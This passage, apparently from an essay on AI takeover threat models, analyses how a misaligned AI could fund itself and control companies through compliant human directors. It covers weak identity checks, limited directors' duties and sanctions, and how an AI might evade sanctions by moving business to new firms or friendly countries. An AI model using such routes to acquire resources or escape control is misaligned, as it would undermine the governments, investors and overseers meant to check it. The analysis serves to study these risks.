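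LoPucki's argument is more persuasive about crime than about raising large sums. The two-company arrangement works only if no outsider becomes a member with real power, so the AI could borrow or sell rights to its profits but could not offer investors a vote. Investors accept weak votes in companies they trust, as they did when Anthropic's founders kept a majority. But a lender who learned that no human was responsible for a company would probably demand far better terms, or cash upfront. An AI seeking billions would do better to act through an ordinary company whose human directors followed its advice, which is what Bayern meant by a willing collaborator.

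*How to Count AIs* (Arbel et al., 2026) proposes a legal form that might make investors safer, an "A-corp" that AIs would run but people would own. It would hold the computing power and other resources its AIs needed, so they would have something to lose if a court ordered it to pay damages. This would raise h for as long as the court could enforce its orders. It would do much less for investors in an enterprise that no longer needed to obey them.

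### What could stop the money

A human usually has to sign for a company at some point, and might refuse. This is a weak obstacle to small deals, because a company can hire people to open accounts, meet customers and appear in court, and few of them will ask who makes the decisions. People at Skyfall already handle the legal documents for the businesses its AI runs. A supplier about to spend $10 billion on a data centre would look more closely at its customer. Its executives would want to meet the customer's managers many times, and an AI would need those managers to be competent, convincing and loyal to it for years.

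Identity checks have a similar weakness. When a company opens an account, American banks generally have to identify a person who controls it and anyone who owns at least 25% of it. These rules assume that the person who appears to be in control really is, so a director who copies every decision from an AI would pass. LoPucki argues that American governments cannot tell who controls the companies they create. In March 2025, the US Treasury stopped requiring companies formed in the United States to report their true owners to it. Better checks would help against anonymous shell companies, but to catch an AI that acts through real people, they would have to examine how a company makes decisions.

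Directors have legal duties that ought to prevent them from simply passing on an AI's decisions. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, every director of a corporation must be human, and directors who make no real effort to supervise the business can be liable. But they owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, not to others an AI might harm. They may also rely in good faith on experts and officers. If the AI's advice had made money for five years, a director might find it harder to justify overruling it than following it. Delaware LLCs can remove most of these duties in their operating agreements. Directors' duties would therefore catch negligence more reliably than they would stop a successful AI from gaining control.

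Sanctions would affect even resellers and suppliers paid in cash, who can ignore h because they don't need the AI to keep its promises, but who still fear fines, prison and losing access to banks. If a government banned all dealings with an enterprise, its shares would become hard to sell, and a chip maker that supplied it would risk losing far more than one order. An AI could respond by moving its business to new companies, since sanctions lists name specific people and organisations, or to a country that welcomed it, as some do in Critch's story. It would have more trouble hiding a data centre that used as much power as a city, or replacing the few firms that make advanced chips. Sanctions look like the most effective of these obstacles for an AI that needs a lot of computing power, provided governments act before they too depend on the AI.

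All this assumes that someone discovers the misalignment. Clear proof would lower every investor's estimate of h, and customers and staff might leave at the same time, as in Subrahmanyam and Titman's cascades. Unclear evidence would have less effect. If a worrying test cut h from 95% to 60%, investing would still be worthwhile at a valuation that left a $10 payoff, but not at one that left $1.50. People who had bought early at low prices might stay while new investors stopped buying.

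Those who learn first may also have reason to keep quiet. A fund that can sell its shares would gain by selling before it warned anyone, although its sales would push down the price and might alert others. A venture capital firm that cannot sell doesn't have that option. Neither does a company waiting for ten years of rent, and exposing its tenant could bankrupt the tenant before the rent is paid.
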